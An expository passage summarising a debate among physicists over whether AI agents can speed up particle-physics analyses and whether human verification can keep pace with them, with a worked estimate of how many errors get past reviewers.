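Moreno and colleagues argue that particle physicists underestimate what agents can already do. They think agents could cut years of programming to months, carry out checks that teams now skip as too tedious, and reanalyse old data that few people still know how to read. Agents would handle the early rounds of review so that people could concentrate on the difficult physics. Greif agrees that human time is the scarcest resource in a collaboration and expects agents to design and run complete analyses within a few years.

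Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich expect agents to move the bottleneck to verification. Mathematicians can have a computer check every step of a proof, but, as Reed and colleagues point out, a physical model involves approximations that only measurements and scientific judgement can test. Moreno and colleagues accept much of this and insist on thorough human verification. They warn that an analysis with a subtle error may be worse than none, because people will trust it.

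The disagreement is mainly about whether people can check the work as fast as agents produce it. Suppose 5% of analyses contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Out of 100 analyses, an average of 0.5 errors would get through. If agents raised the number of analyses to 1,000 and reviewers were just as thorough, about five errors would get through. If the same reviewers had a tenth of the time for each analysis and caught only half the errors, about 25 would get through. Among 1,000 independent searches with no signal, chance should also produce one or two three-sigma excesses, even after each search has corrected for its own look-elsewhere effect.

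Agents can do some of the extra checking, such as rerunning code, tracing numbers and repeating a fit with different software. But the code in the Higgs analysis ran correctly, and somebody had to ask where the 35% background uncertainty came from to find that it was arbitrary.
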